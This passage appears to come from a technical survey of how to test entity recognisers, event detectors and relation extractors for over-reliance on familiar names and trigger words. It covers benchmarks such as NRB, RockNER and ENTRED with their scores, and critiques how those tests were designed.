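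The minimum score across groups is unreliable when there are many small groups. Suppose a tagger is right 90% of the time on every one of 50 groups, and each group has five test mentions. The chance that at least one group scores 60% or lower is about 99%. An auditor can avoid this by pooling the minority cells of each label, setting a minimum group size and reporting a confidence interval with the score.

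A low score on minority cells is better evidence of reliance on names than a low score on a tail class, but the auditor still has to apply the earlier error-counting rule to each sentence. In one candidate from Nan and colleagues, the older recogniser labelled "chinese" as a nationality in a sentence about "the coding method of chinese characters".

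## Testing entity recognisers with misleading and replaced names

Ordinary test sets contain few names with an unusual label, so researchers create special test sets. Some collect real sentences in which the name suggests one type and the context shows another, like the one about Obama in Fukui Prefecture. Others replace the names in an existing labelled test set.

Real sentences with misleading names are the better test of whether names override clear context in a recogniser's predictions. They are rare, so finding them means searching a large body of text. Replacing names is easier, and it can show whether a recogniser's accuracy depends on which names are in the test set. But a recogniser can fail on a replaced name for reasons other than a misleading association, such as not detecting that the new word is a name.

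### How NRB was built

Ghaddar and colleagues built NRB (short for "name regularity bias"), a benchmark of 5,275 sentences with misleading names. They included only names of persons, locations and organisations, which most datasets label. They also used only names of one capitalised word, so that it would not be difficult to find where a name starts and ends.

Ghaddar and colleagues began with Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, which list the articles a reader might want when searching for an ambiguous term. The page for "Bromwich" links to West Bromwich, its football club and the rugby player Kenny Bromwich. They looked up the type of each article's subject in Freebase, a database of facts about entities. They assumed the term has that type throughout the article, so every "Bromwich" in the player's article counts as a person. This gave about 440,000 mentions.

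The Stanford tagger, an older program without a pretrained encoder, and a context-only tagger then filtered the mentions. A mention qualified if the Stanford tagger predicted the wrong type with a confidence above 0.85 and the context-only tagger predicted the right type with a probability at least 0.25 higher than that of any other type. In "Bromwich made his NRL debut for the Melbourne Storm", the Stanford tagger labelled "Bromwich" an organisation with a confidence of 0.97. The context-only tagger gave person a probability of 0.58 and organisation 0.30, so the mention qualified.

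For the context-only tagger, Ghaddar and colleagues trained a simple language model on a copy of Wikipedia in which the Stanford tagger had replaced each name with its type. The model could then score how likely each type was in a name's place. The final human check removed only 1.3% of the selected sentences.

### The control set

A recogniser trained on news could score low on NRB because it does badly on Wikipedia text or does not know the names. To check this, Ghaddar and colleagues built a control set of 5,192 sentences called WTS (for "witness"). It has the same ambiguous terms as NRB, but in sentences that both taggers labelled correctly. For "Obama", it has a sentence about the president.

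The table gives F1 scores for recognisers trained on CoNLL-2003. The first three use an LSTM that reads word vectors from a pretrained model (Flair, ELMo or BERT). For the last two, training adjusts BERT itself (fine-tuning).

| Recogniser | CoNLL-2003 test | NRB | WTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flair-LSTM | 93.03 | 27.56 | 99.58 |
| ELMo-LSTM | 92.47 | 31.65 | 98.24 |
| BERT-LSTM | 91.94 | 38.34 | 98.08 |
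| BERT-base | 92.19 | 75.54 | 98.67 |
| BERT-large | 92.86 | 75.55 | 98.51 |

Flair scored highest on the ordinary test and lowest on NRB, so the ordinary test did not reveal the problem. Flair's near-perfect score on WTS rules out unfamiliar names and Wikipedia's style as the main causes. Boundary errors were not the cause either, since the recognisers scored above 99.2 on NRB for finding where names begin and end.

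WTS does not show whether a recogniser can use context in Wikipedia sentences. Ghaddar and colleagues chose sentences in which the context-only tagger's top two types were less than 0.1 apart, so the context gives little help. The name's usual type is correct in these sentences, so a recogniser that ignored context could score close to 100. A further control could keep the NRB sentences but insert names with no strong link to any type. This would test whether some of the errors on NRB come from contexts that are hard to interpret whatever the name. BERT's score of about 75 suggests that most of the contexts can be interpreted.

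More data of the same kind did not help. OntoNotes is about four times as large as CoNLL-2003, but BERT-large trained on OntoNotes scored 75.41 on NRB. BERT-large also did no better than the smaller BERT-base.

The problem also occurs in other languages. Ghaddar and colleagues machine-translated both sets into seven languages and discarded sentences that changed too much when translated back. Fine-tuned BERT models scored between 54.3 and 72.3 on the translated NRB, and between 86.2 and 95.6 on the translated WTS. The scores are not strictly comparable across languages, because the researchers discarded between 19% and 53% of the NRB sentences.

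### Why BERT does better

BERT-LSTM and BERT-base both use what BERT learned in pretraining, but their NRB scores differ by 37 points. Good word vectors are therefore not enough if a new network has to learn from scratch how to use them.

BERT's advantage depends on its pretraining rather than its size. When Ghaddar and colleagues enlarged the ELMo-LSTM, its scores fell. When they cut BERT-base to four layers, it still scored 52 on NRB, well above all three LSTM recognisers. But when they gave BERT random starting weights everywhere except in its embedding layer, which turns words into vectors, its NRB score fell to the level of the LSTMs and its scores on the ordinary tests dropped by 12 to 15 points.

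Ghaddar and colleagues attribute the advantage to BERT's pretraining. BERT learns to predict hidden words from the rest of the sentence, and a recogniser needs the same skill to label a misleading name correctly. Fine-tuning is brief and uses a small learning rate, so it may leave this skill largely intact. Keeping half of BERT's layers fixed during fine-tuning raised the NRB score further, which fits this explanation.

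The experiments are stronger evidence for pretraining in general than for hidden-word prediction. A direct test would be to fine-tune a similar network pretrained to predict the next word instead of hidden words. BERT may also have benefited from having Wikipedia in its pretraining data, since the NRB sentences come from there. Ghaddar and colleagues suggest this as a reason why BERT-LSTM beat ELMo-LSTM. It can't explain the gap between BERT-LSTM and BERT-base, because both used a BERT pretrained on Wikipedia.

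### Names from different countries

Agarwal, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Entity-Switched Datasets*, replaced every person's name in the CoNLL-2003 test set with a single name typical of one country. They repeated this with 20 names per country and averaged the results. The training data stayed the same. The table gives BERT's word-level scores for recognising people's names in some of the name sets.

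| Names in the test set | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.3 | 98.1 | 98.2 |
| Common US | 98.4 | 99.7 | 99.1 |
| Indian | 98.4 | 98.8 | 98.6 |
| Ethiopian | 98.3 | 90.6 | 94.1 |
| Difficult US | 98.1 | 88.5 | 92.3 |
| Indonesian | 97.8 | 85.8 | 92.0 |
| Vietnamese | 98.0 | 84.2 | 89.8 |

The contexts are the same in every row, so the differences come from the names. Precision barely changes, while recall varies by more than 15 points. BERT misses many of the Vietnamese names, but it does not wrongly label many more words as persons. Common US names are easier for it than the originals, so replacing names can also raise a score.

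National origin is only part of the explanation. The "difficult" US set combines Native American and African American names with names that are also place names or ordinary words, such as "Madison" and "Brown". Some Vietnamese names, such as "My On", also look like English words. An older LSTM recogniser had an F1 of only 37.9 on that name.

The researchers used a version of BERT that converts all text to lower case, so it could not use capital letters to spot unfamiliar names. This can't fully explain the missed names, because two LSTM recognisers that kept the capitals had a recall of only about 78% on Vietnamese names.

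In another experiment, Agarwal and colleagues replaced locations and organisations as well. BERT's F1 across all types fell from 94.4 to 91.5 with Indian names and to 88.2 with Vietnamese ones. Again, recall fell but precision did not. Recognisers sometimes made errors even when the context was very clear. For example, the older LSTM recogniser labelled "Tien Phong", a Vietnamese newspaper, as a person even though it came straight after the words "the Italian newspaper".

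### RockNER

*RockNER* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2021) automates the replacement of names in OntoNotes. It links each name to its Wikidata entry, looks up the entry's detailed class and picks another member of that class. For example, "Bari" can replace "Beijing" because both are in the class "big city". For persons, it combines real first, middle and last names at random.

They replaced about 93% of the names in the test set. This reduced the share of distinct words in names that had occurred in the training data from 68% to 31%.

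They also changed the context by hiding up to three words at a time and filling the gaps with words that BERT ranked between 100th and 200th. They intended this to produce unusual but grammatical sentences. The table gives F1 scores for four recognisers on the original test set and on the altered versions, which together form the OntoRock benchmark.

| Recogniser | Original | Names replaced | Context changed | Both |
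|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLSTM-CRF | 84.6 | 40.5 | 77.3 | 32.4 |
| BERT-CRF | 90.6 | 59.2 | 85.8 | 54.6 |
| Flair | 90.7 | 59.6 | 86.1 | 55.3 |
| RoBERTa-CRF | 92.4 | 63.4 | 87.2 | 58.5 |

The researchers conclude that recognisers memorise names instead of reasoning from context, because replacing names hurt performance much more than changing the context did. But the two changes were not equally large, since they replaced nearly every name but only about two context words per sentence.

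The way the researchers chose the new names also lowers the scores. They ran the recognisers on each candidate name without a surrounding sentence and kept only names that the recognisers got wrong. This is a reasonable way to test whether context can correct a wrong prediction made from the name alone, but it means that RoBERTa's score of 63.4 doesn't estimate how well it handles new names in general. The context changes have a similar bias, because the researchers selected altered sentences that lowered BLSTM-CRF's score.

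Confusion between types accounts for less than half of the extra errors. RoBERTa got both the type and the boundaries right for 62.6% of the replaced names, compared with 86.4% of the 494 names that stayed in place. The difference of about 24 points breaks down as follows:

| Error | Extra errors on replaced names (points) |
|---|---|
| Right boundaries, wrong type | 9.8 |
| Right type, wrong boundaries | 7.4 |
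| No label | 3.7 |
| Both wrong | 2.9 |

Some of the new names are long, and their boundaries are hard to identify. In one sentence about the New Year holiday, "Restoration Day of the Independent Czech State" replaced "New Year", and RoBERTa labelled part of the new name as a nationality.

### Shuffling names across types

Ghaddar and colleagues also tried a harsher test, in which they shuffled names across types in the CoNLL-2003 test set but left the labels unchanged. A city's name could replace a person's name and still have the label "person". BERT-large, trained on the unaltered data, scored 25.46.

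This is about the score we would expect from a recogniser that relies only on names. In the CoNLL-2003 training set, two randomly chosen mentions have the same type 26.5% of the time. If the test set has similar proportions, a recogniser that gave every shuffled name its usual type would be correct about as often.

The test exaggerates the fault, however, because following the name is often correct, as in "James won the league". The human judgments in *Interpretability Analysis for Named Entity Recognition* suggest that context determines the type for roughly 55% of name words in CoNLL-2003. Suppose an ideal reader follows the context in those cases and the name in the other 45%. The reader's answers would match the shuffled test's labels only about 67% of the time:

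$$0.55 + 0.45 \times 0.265 \approx 0.67$$

Another problem is that names are a reliable guide to the correct label in the training data but useless in the test. Lin and colleagues retrained a BERT tagger on altered names and it did much better, although they used a different dataset.

Shuffling names within each type lowers scores much less. When Srinivasan and Vajjala (2023) did this to CoNLL-2003 in *A Multilingual Evaluation of NER Robustness to Adversarial Inputs*, the F1 scores of three recognisers fell from 0.91 or 0.92 to between 0.87 and 0.89. On a set of social media posts, the score of the one recogniser they tested rose from 0.60 to 0.63. This is a mild test, because the names all come from the same test set and are just as familiar as before. But it shows that most of the 67-point drop in Ghaddar and colleagues' test comes from moving names between types rather than from putting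 names in new sentences.

### Faults in test design

**Implausible replacements.** Srinivasan and Vajjala's shuffled data changes a sentence in which a spokesman "told Reuters" to one in which he "told Watford". If a recogniser gets such a sentence wrong, the strange wording could be the reason. In two of their six altered test sets, Vajjala and Balasubramaniam gave every person a woman's name, which leaves many of those names next to "he" and "his".

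To avoid such problems, Agarwal and colleagues sorted organisations into categories such as banks, newspapers and sports teams, and replaced each one with another of the same kind. Even so, in one of their altered sentences, Dhanbad, an Indian city, replaces Japan as the team defending the Asian Cup title.

Replacing a name with another that seems to be of the same type can change the correct label. Srinivasan and Vajjala took a sentence about a "costly blunder by Syria" in a football match and replaced "Syria" with "Hyderabad". The recogniser labelled "Hyderabad" as an organisation, which they counted as an error. But under the CoNLL-2003 rule for sports teams, a city's team is an organisation, so the recogniser was probably right.

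Altering a test sentence can make its original label wrong. New human labels solve this problem. In *FLUKE*, Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to alter test sentences, asked people to label the results without seeing the original labels, and discarded sentences that people could not label with confidence.

A recogniser can miss a name because its spelling is unfamiliar, without having learned a misleading association. In the Ethiopian version of Agarwal and colleagues' test, BERT found 90.6% of the name words, while an LSTM that also read individual letters found 98.6%. The contexts were the same for both models, so at least some of the difference probably comes from how they process unfamiliar spellings.

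Random strings are harder still. Lin and colleagues considered CoNLL-2003 and OntoNotes unsuitable for their experiments because these datasets label only proper names, not phrases such as "the president". When a random string replaces a name, nothing distinguishes it from an unlabelled phrase in the same position.

A recogniser may mislabel a name because the name is unfamiliar or because it usually has a different label. To tell these causes apart, a tester can try three names in turn in a sentence whose context determines the type, such as Toronto, Ouagadougou and Jackson in "The flight to X leaves in two hours". All three are cities, but "Jackson" is also a common surname. If the recogniser fails only on "Jackson", it is probably following the name's usual label. If it also fails on "Ouagadougou", the problem may be unfamiliarity. The tester would need many such sets, because one sentence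 is weak evidence.

**Selection by a tagger's errors.** NRB contains only sentences that the Stanford tagger got wrong, so that tagger would score zero on it. Similar recognisers will share many of its mistakes, while a very different one may have weaknesses that NRB does not cover. This could explain some of BERT's lead over the LSTMs, but not why BERT lost that lead when it started from random weights.

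Because of this selection, the NRB score is also not an error rate for ambiguous names in general. The 5,275 sentences are about 1.2% of the 440,000 mentions that Ghaddar and colleagues started with. Flair's errors on NRB therefore amount to less than 1% of those mentions, though it probably made others in the sentences that the filter left out. It would be better to pick names by their label counts in the training data and have people check the contexts. If a model is needed for the selection, it should not be one of those being tested.

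### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recognisers built on large language models now match or slightly exceed the older ones on ordinary tests. In *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition*, Zhan, Wang and Huang (2026) fine-tuned eight open models to copy out a sentence and mark the names in it. The best, LLaMA 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, scored 93.85 on CoNLL-2003. That is less than a point above Flair's score in the NRB study, which showed that such a score is a poor guide to how well a recogniser handles misleading names.

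Zhan and colleagues also tested whether these recognisers rely on memorised links between names and labels. They replaced the labels with arbitrary letters, such as "C" for location, and F1 changed by less than 0.2 points on average. This shows that the models don't need meaningful label names. Zhan and colleagues conclude that the models do not rely on memorisation, but the test doesn't establish this, because the names stayed the same and a model could still learn from the training data that "Philadelphia" usually has a particular letter.

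Their error analysis suggests that the problem may persist. Wrong entity types made up 38.2% of LLaMA's errors, compared with 29.0% for an older BERT recogniser. For example, LLaMA labelled "Permian" in "Permian cash prices" as a location, but the annotation guidelines class adjectives formed from names as "miscellaneous". Zhan and colleagues attribute this error to knowledge from pretraining that links the word to a region. It could also have occurred because the model had not fully learned an unusual annotation rule.

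Results still depend heavily on which names are in the text. Otmakhova and colleagues replaced names and cultural references with ones from regions that are probably rare in training data, such as Central Asia and Oceania. They then measured how much the score of each sentence changed:

$$U=\frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}|m_i-o_i|$$

Here $o_i$ and $m_i$ are the F1 scores for sentence $i$ before and after the change, and $N$ is the number of sentences. $U$ was 22.0 for a prompted GPT-5 and 25.1 for a fine-tuned BERT, each model's highest value among 17 kinds of alteration. However, $U$ counts improvements as well as losses, and the new names were usually easier to recognise. A high value therefore means that the results are unstable, not that the models do worse on names from these regions. Each test also had only about 100 sentences.

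Pham and colleagues found that recognition of rare personal names varies greatly with the sentence around them. For names that resemble places, the sentences included the pronoun "she", as in "I recently visited Italys. She was as charming as always." In these sentences, the 12 language models found between 80% and 98% of the names, and a large recogniser from the Flair library found 93%. For names that resemble minerals, the language models found between 3% and 61%, and Flair found 41%. The comparison is imperfect because both the names and the sentences differ, but it suggests that the models use context when it points to a person.

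Over all the rare names, Flair found 83%, GPT-5 72% and GPT-5-mini 86%. Two newer models tested later, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash, found 92 to 93% without wrongly reporting any other names. Their results show clear progress on unfamiliar names but are weaker evidence about misleading ones, because names like "Italys" only resemble a word with another meaning, whereas "Obama" in NRB is a well-known name strongly linked to the wrong type.

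## Testing event detectors and relation extractors

A test for event detectors should keep the trigger word and change the sentence around it. Testers can check whether a name misleads a recogniser by replacing the name and keeping the context, but this does not work for triggers, because the trigger is part of what makes the sentence report the event. In "a cameraman died in the Palestine Hotel", an example from Nan and colleagues, "died" expresses a Die event. If we replace it with "slept", the event disappears, and a detector that still predicted Die would be wrong.

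*Honey or Poison?* (2021) calls this difficulty the "trigger curse". A detector generalises badly if it relies too heavily on triggers and misses events if it relies on them too little. The paper studies few-shot event detection, in which a model sees only a handful of labelled examples of each new event type. One system in its comparison, which suppresses information about the trigger word, had a micro F1 of 53.9, against 67.3 for the basic version.

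Some triggers carry almost no information of their own. The Linguistic Data Consortium's *ACE (Automatic Content Extraction) English Annotation Guidelines for Events* (2005), used to label ACE 2005, gives the example "The two were married on July 20. It was a joyous Event." Annotators had to tag "It" as a mention of the marriage, but a detector can identify the event only by using the previous sentence.

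### A few words cover most events

*Honey or Poison?* reports that the five most common triggers of each event type account for 78% of event occurrences in ACE 2005. With 33 types, that is at most 165 pairs of a word and a type. A detector that memorised those pairs could find most events without using the rest of the sentence, and the paper concludes that existing models are close to being "trigger matchers" of this kind.

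The 78% measures how many events a matcher could find, but not how often it would be wrong, which depends on how often the same words occur without the event. For some words, the risk of a false match is small. *MsPrompt* (2023) notes that "war" almost always has the label Attack in ACE 2005. Matching is a sensible strategy for such a word, and ordinary test sentences can't show whether the detector uses anything else.

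*MsPrompt* describes three ways to draw test examples of an event type. Instance-uniform sampling draws examples at random, so common triggers dominate the test as they do the data. Trigger-uniform sampling gives every distinct trigger the same weight. Confusion sampling draws only examples whose triggers resemble those of other event types.

A detector's score can change greatly depending on whether the test set samples instances or triggers uniformly. Suppose an event type has 100 examples, of which five common triggers account for 78 and 22 other triggers account for one each. A detector that knows only the five common triggers would find 78% of the events in an instance-uniform sample, but only 5 out of 27, or 19%, in a trigger-uniform sample.

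Trigger-uniform sampling mainly measures how well a detector handles rare words. Confusion sampling tests for misleading triggers more directly, because it selects words that could suggest the wrong event type. But both methods sample only real events, so they can't show whether a detector raises a false alarm when a familiar trigger word appears without its event.

### The ambiguity test

The ambiguity test in *Honey or Poison?* adds negative sentences, which contain the same words as the triggers but do not express the event. The paper's example is "run", since a person can run for office or run an organisation. A detector trained to treat one of these as an event should not flag the other. Every system in the comparison scored lower when the test included such sentences.

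The direction of this change is expected, because extra negative sentences contain no events to find and so can add false alarms but not correct answers. Suppose a detector finds 70 of 100 events and raises 30 false alarms, for an F1 of 70. If the added sentences produce another 40 false alarms, its precision falls to 50% and its F1 to 58, although its output on the original sentences is the same.

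For comparison, the tester could add the same number of negative sentences without the trigger words. If the score falls much further with the ambiguous sentences than with these, the familiar trigger words are probably responsible. The drop in F1 also depends on how many sentences the tester adds, so the false-alarm rate on those sentences is easier to interpret.

### "Attack" and "killed"

Nan and colleagues report that "attack" in MAVEN is labeled Attack 545 times, Terrorism 44 times and no event 230 times. A pure trigger matcher that always answers "Attack" would be right on 545 of 589 events (92.5%) if it were given the triggers and only had to choose the type. If it also had to decide whether each use is an event, it would be right on 545 of 819 uses (66.5%).

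Its micro F1 on these 819 uses would be 77, even though it gets every Terrorism event and every non-event wrong. Of its 274 errors, 230 are on non-events, so a test that contained only real events would miss most of the errors.

Confusion between Attack and Terrorism is also harder to judge. Nan and colleagues give the example of a sentence about a suicide attack on a CIA facility, which two earlier systems mislabelled. A suicide attack is still an attack, so such an error may result from how similar the two types are rather than from a failure to use the context.

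Their example from ACE 2005 uses a label that is not in the dataset's guidelines. They say "killed" has the label SW:Quit in 19 training instances, and they illustrate this label with "The program was killed". The guidelines, from the Linguistic Data Consortium, list 33 event types, and none concerns software. The example shows how the error could arise, but it is not evidence that the error occurs in ACE 2005. Their count of 511 Die events for "killed" also needs checking against the data, because it would mean that one word accounts for almost a tenth of the dataset's events.

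ACE 2005 has a real ambiguity of this kind, between the Die and Execute event types. In *Keyword-Centric Prompting for One-Shot Event Detection with Self-Generated Rationale Enhancements*, Li and Deng (2025) asked a language model whether the sentence "Police have arrested four people in connection with the killings" contained an execution. The model chose "killings" as the trigger. Execute covers only killings by the state, and nothing in the sentence suggests one.

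### How to build an ambiguity test

The tester starts by listing the most common trigger words for each event type in the training data, because a detector can learn a strong link only for words it has seen often. For each word, the tester needs sentences where the word triggers its usual event type, sentences where it triggers another type, and sentences where it triggers none. The sentences with the usual type serve as a control, because without them a detector that never reported an event would pass.

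Much of this material already exists. The tester can search the non-triggers in the MAVEN training set for familiar words such as "attack". For meanings that the dataset lacks, such as running a company, the tester can consult a dictionary and search other text.

Wen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Single- to Cross-Document*, offer a list of situations to look for. They had GPT-5.2 mark events in news articles, checked the results by hand and sorted the mistakes into six groups:

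| Source of the false alarm | What the model wrongly marks as an event |
|---|---|
| No occurrence | A plan, intention or prediction |
| Negated claim | Something that the text says did not happen |
| Assumption | A condition, hypothesis or piece of advice |
| Abstraction | A figure of speech |
| Named entity | A noun for a participant, a result or a named event |
| Narrative | A word that describes or comments on an event |

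These groups follow the definition of an event that Wen and colleagues chose, and other datasets have different rules. Wen and colleagues exclude future events, but under the ACE guidelines, "merger" is a trigger in a phrase about a merger likely to be completed later in the year. A tester who used the first group to test an ACE detector would count correct answers as false alarms.

Some words are labeled as non-events because of an annotation rule, not a change in meaning. Under the ACE guidelines, "the injured soldier" contains an Injure event, but "The injured were rushed to St John Macomb Medical Center" does not, because "injured" already serves there as the mention of a person. The word means the same in both, so a detector that marks an event in the second may have captured the meaning correctly without having learned the rule. Testers should report such cases separately from words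 like "run", whose meaning changes with context.

People who know the guidelines should then label the sentences without seeing the original labels, and the tester should drop any on which they disagree. The detector's errors fall into two kinds, each with its own rate:

$$\text{false-alarm rate}=\frac{\text{non-events given an event type}}{\text{all non-events}}$$

$$\text{confusion rate}=\frac{\text{events found but given the wrong type}}{\text{all events found}}$$

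On the "attack" counts, the matcher has a false-alarm rate of 100% and a confusion rate of 7.5%. False alarms suggest that the detector needs more training examples in which the word doesn't refer to an event, and confusions that it needs more examples of the rarer type. The tester should also report how many events the detector misses, since a detector can avoid both errors by reporting very few events.

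The tester can check whether the trigger word caused a false alarm by replacing it with a word that has only the intended meaning, such as "manage" for "run" in a sentence about a company. If the false alarm disappears, the detector was probably reacting to "run".

### Rare event types in recent models

Fine-tuned models still do much worse on rare event types. In experiments by Nan and colleagues, BERT's macro F1 on ACE 2005 was 76.8 for types with many training examples and 48.9 for types with few. On MAVEN, the scores were 89.4 and 61.8.

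Al Monsur and colleagues found the same pattern in newer language models. They divided the MAVEN event types into four groups by frequency, and all four models they compared this way, including versions of Llama and Qwen, did worst on the rarest group. The table gives their overall MAVEN results for some of the fine-tuned and prompted models.

| Model | Method | Micro F1 | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
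| RoBERTa-base | Fine-tuned | 68.9 | 61.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Fine-tuned, with added sentence context | 68.1 | 62.1 |
| BERT-base | Fine-tuned | 67.6 | 56.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | Prompted with labelled examples | 64.0 | 54.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | Prompted with instructions only | 36.1 | 24.1 |

The best Llama model is only 0.7 points ahead of RoBERTa on macro F1, although RoBERTa is far smaller and older. BERT's micro F1 is close to theirs, but its macro F1 is about 5 to 6 points lower, which suggests it is weaker on less common types.

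The prompted model probably trails the fine-tuned ones by more than the table suggests. Al Monsur and colleagues define macro F1 as usual, as the average of the F1 scores for each type. But their macro scores for prompting with examples match, to within about 0.02 points, the F1 we get by first averaging precision and recall over types, which is never lower than the average of the separate F1 scores. Calculating it this way would raise BERT-base's score from 56.1 to 58.8.

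The very low scores with instructions alone do not reliably measure how well the model recognises events, because the prompt that Al Monsur and colleagues print for this setting does not list MAVEN's event types. The model could recognise an event and still give it a name that did not match MAVEN's.

The added sentence context addresses a weakness of models such as Llama, which process text from left to right and so compute the vector for "run" before they reach "for office". Al Monsur and colleagues averaged the vectors of all the words in the sentence and used the average to adjust each word's vector. In a one-billion-parameter version of Llama, this raised macro F1 from 59.3 to 61.4 but micro F1 only from 67.8 to 68.1. The larger gain in macro F1 suggests that context matters more for the less common types. In the three-billion-parameter version, macro F1 rose by only 0.4 points, and all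 the results come from a single split of the data.

Fine-tuning has less of an advantage over prompting when there is little data. RAMS, a news dataset, has about 66 event mentions per type, compared with about 700 in MAVEN. On RAMS, fine-tuned RoBERTa had a macro F1 of 30.9 and prompted Llama had 27.9.

Li and Deng made every type rare by giving the model only one example of each. They asked about one event type at a time, first with a plain prompt, then with a list of typical trigger words, and finally with the list and written reasons for accepting or rejecting each candidate. These are the F1 scores on one version of ACE 2005:

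| Model | Plain prompt | With trigger words | With trigger words and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 8.9 | 38.6 | 45.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.5 | 38.0 | 43.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 34.0 | 49.6 | 57.6 |

The best fine-tuned system in the comparison scored 44.8 with the same amount of data, so a well-designed prompt can beat fine-tuning when examples are this scarce. The scores don't measure how well prompted models handle event types that are rare in real text, because the test set still contains mostly common types such as Attack.

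Plain prompts fail mainly through false alarms. With two examples per event type, Llama 2 found 60.8% of the events, but its precision was only 5.4%. Adding a list of typical triggers raised precision to 32.7% but lowered recall somewhat. The list also introduced trigger matching. For example, a model given "form" as a typical word for the founding of an organisation reported such an event in a sentence about countries "forming an antiwar bloc". With a version of the prompt that included written reasons, the model rejected this event. No version stopped a model from treating "divorce" as the trigger of a Marry event.

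Larger and more recent models are better at rejecting words that only look like events. Wen and colleagues gave models 330 Chinese news sentences, each with three to six candidate triggers. The wrong candidates came from the six groups of false alarms. Claude 4.5 Opus scored a micro F1 of 85.5, GPT-5.2 Pro 84.0 and DeepSeek-V3.2 81.7. Gemini 3 Pro scored 71.5 and the smaller Claude 4.5 Haiku 61.0.

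The ranking may not be entirely fair, because the groups came from GPT-5.2's errors and because DeepSeek-V3.2 proposed the original triggers. The task also involves no event types, so it measures false alarms but not whether these models confuse a rare type with a common one.

### Matching triggers across documents

Triggers can also mislead programs that decide whether two reports describe the same event, a task called event coreference resolution. A shared word such as "convicted" is useful evidence that two reports describe the same murder trial, but reports of different trials may also share it, and then only the people, places and dates distinguish the events.

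Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Argument-Centric Causal Intervention Method for Mitigating Bias in Cross-Document Event Coreference Resolution*, found that in the training sets of ECB+ and the Gun Violence Corpus, mentions of the same event usually have similar triggers, while mentions of different events usually do not. ECB+ covers 43 news topics. The Gun Violence Corpus covers only shootings and their aftermath, so many of its reports describe different events in the same words.

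Language models that do well on ECB+ do badly on the Gun Violence Corpus. Yao and colleagues measured precision as the share of mentions grouped together that belong together. GPT-3.5 Turbo had a precision of 78.6% on ECB+ and 35.4% on the Gun Violence Corpus, although its recall was slightly higher on the latter (82.6% against 81.0%). It merged many separate shootings. We would expect this error from a model that matches triggers, but reports of different shootings also share much other vocabulary, so the trigger may not be the only cause.

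The researchers' method reduces the influence of the trigger and increases that of the participants, times and places. On ECB+, it averaged 88.4 across three coreference measures, compared with 87.9 without the trigger correction and 87.2 with neither component. The half-point gain from the trigger correction is weak evidence that trigger matching was a major source of error. These scores depend on a filter that uses the correct answers to select which pairs of mentions to compare. With an ordinary filter, the method scored 82.7 and the system it builds on scored 80.3.

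A more direct test would separately score pairs of mentions that share a trigger but describe different events, and pairs that describe the same event with different triggers, such as "shot" and "opened fire". A program that relies on matching triggers would wrongly treat the first kind of pair as one event and the second as two.

### Pairs of names in relation extraction

In relation extraction, the shortcut is to predict the label from the pair of names. A model trained on many examples where "Paris" and "France" have the label "is in" may give that label to "She has written books about Paris and France". Paris is in France, but the sentence doesn't express that, and the task is to label the relation the sentence expresses.

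Wang, Hooi and colleagues (2023), in *How Fragile is Relation Extraction under Entity Replacements?*, looked for this shortcut in TACRED, a widely used dataset, and in two corrected versions of it. When they gave a model only the names, it still predicted the correct relation in more than 70% of the test instances. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the instances express no relation, since a model could get those right by default. But the test set does reuse names heavily. Only 420 different names appear as the first member of the pair across 15,509 instances, and one of them, "ShopperTrak", appears there 270 times.

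Wang and colleagues built a benchmark called ENTRED to test the effect of names. They checked the labels on the names and discarded the test instances with errors, which were more than 10% of the total, leaving 12,419 instances. They then replaced the names of people and organisations with random names of the same type, taken from a list of 902,007 people and 24,933 organisations in Wikipedia. They kept other kinds of name because replacing them was more likely to change the meaning of the sentence.

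| Model | F1 on TACRED | F1 on ENTRED | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| LUKE | 72.7 | 45.0 | 38% |
| IRE | 74.6 | 49.3 | 34% |

The paper reports a 44% drop for LUKE, but the drop calculated from LUKE's two scores is 38%. LUKE scored 61.7 on ENTRED with CoRE, a method that corrects for the influence of names at prediction time.

These drops are close to a worst case. After each round of replacements, Wang and colleagues kept the instances that the model still labelled correctly and gave them new names, for up to 200 rounds. Suppose that only one random replacement in 100 would mislead the model on a particular sentence. The chance that at least one of 200 does so is

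$$1-0.99^{200}\approx 0.87$$

so the sentence will probably count as an error. The score on ENTRED therefore doesn't estimate how often a model fails on a new pair of names. A single round of random replacements would be a better estimate. The 200 rounds instead show how many predictions hold up whatever the names are, and by that standard both models kept more than 60% of their original F1.

Another of their results makes it unlikely that discarding faulty instances caused the drops. A version of IRE given each name's type but not the name itself scored 60.9 on TACRED and 61.3 on ENTRED. Replacing names doesn't change this version's input, so its score should have fallen if the remaining sentences were harder.

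It is less clear whether the new names mislead the models or are merely unfamiliar. Wang and colleagues print six of LUKE's errors. In one, the sentence expresses no relation, but LUKE predicts "members" when the new names are those of a national association and a local chapter. This is the same kind of error as with "Obama" in Fukui Prefecture. In four of the other five, LUKE predicts that there is no relation. For example, it no longer identifies a mother and daughter after the researchers replace their names, although the sentence still contains the word "mother". It may simply have failed to link two unfamiliar names.

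A tester could separate the two causes by adapting the three-name test for entity recognisers. This would mean putting three pairs of names into the same sentence in turn: one that usually has the correct relation in the training data, one that usually has a different relation, and one that never occurs in that data.

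## Testing language models that label text from a prompt

A large language model can label names from written instructions, without any training on the dataset that defines the task. A prompt might list the entity types, show a few labelled sentences and ask for the type of "Obama" in a new one. The model may never have seen the OntoNotes labels, so the 13 to 2 split for "Gardens" is a poor guide to how it will label that name. But it may have learned from other training data to link the name to a label.

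### Where the associations come from

Pretraining is one source of bias. A model pretrained on text where "Obama" nearly always means the president already strongly associates the name with him. Pretraining can also favour some labels over others. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) describes "common token bias", a tendency to choose labels whose words are common in the pretraining text, so a model might prefer "person" to "geopolitical entity" regardless of the name.

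Instruction tuning, which further trains a model to follow instructions, can strengthen or weaken these links. The examples in the prompt can add others. The same paper lists a majority bias towards labels that appear often in the prompt and a recency bias towards labels that appear near its end.

An auditor can partly separate these sources. If an error persists after the auditor removes the examples from the prompt, the examples did not cause it. If the developer has released versions of the model from before and after instruction tuning, comparing them shows the effect of the tuning.

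### Auditing without the training data

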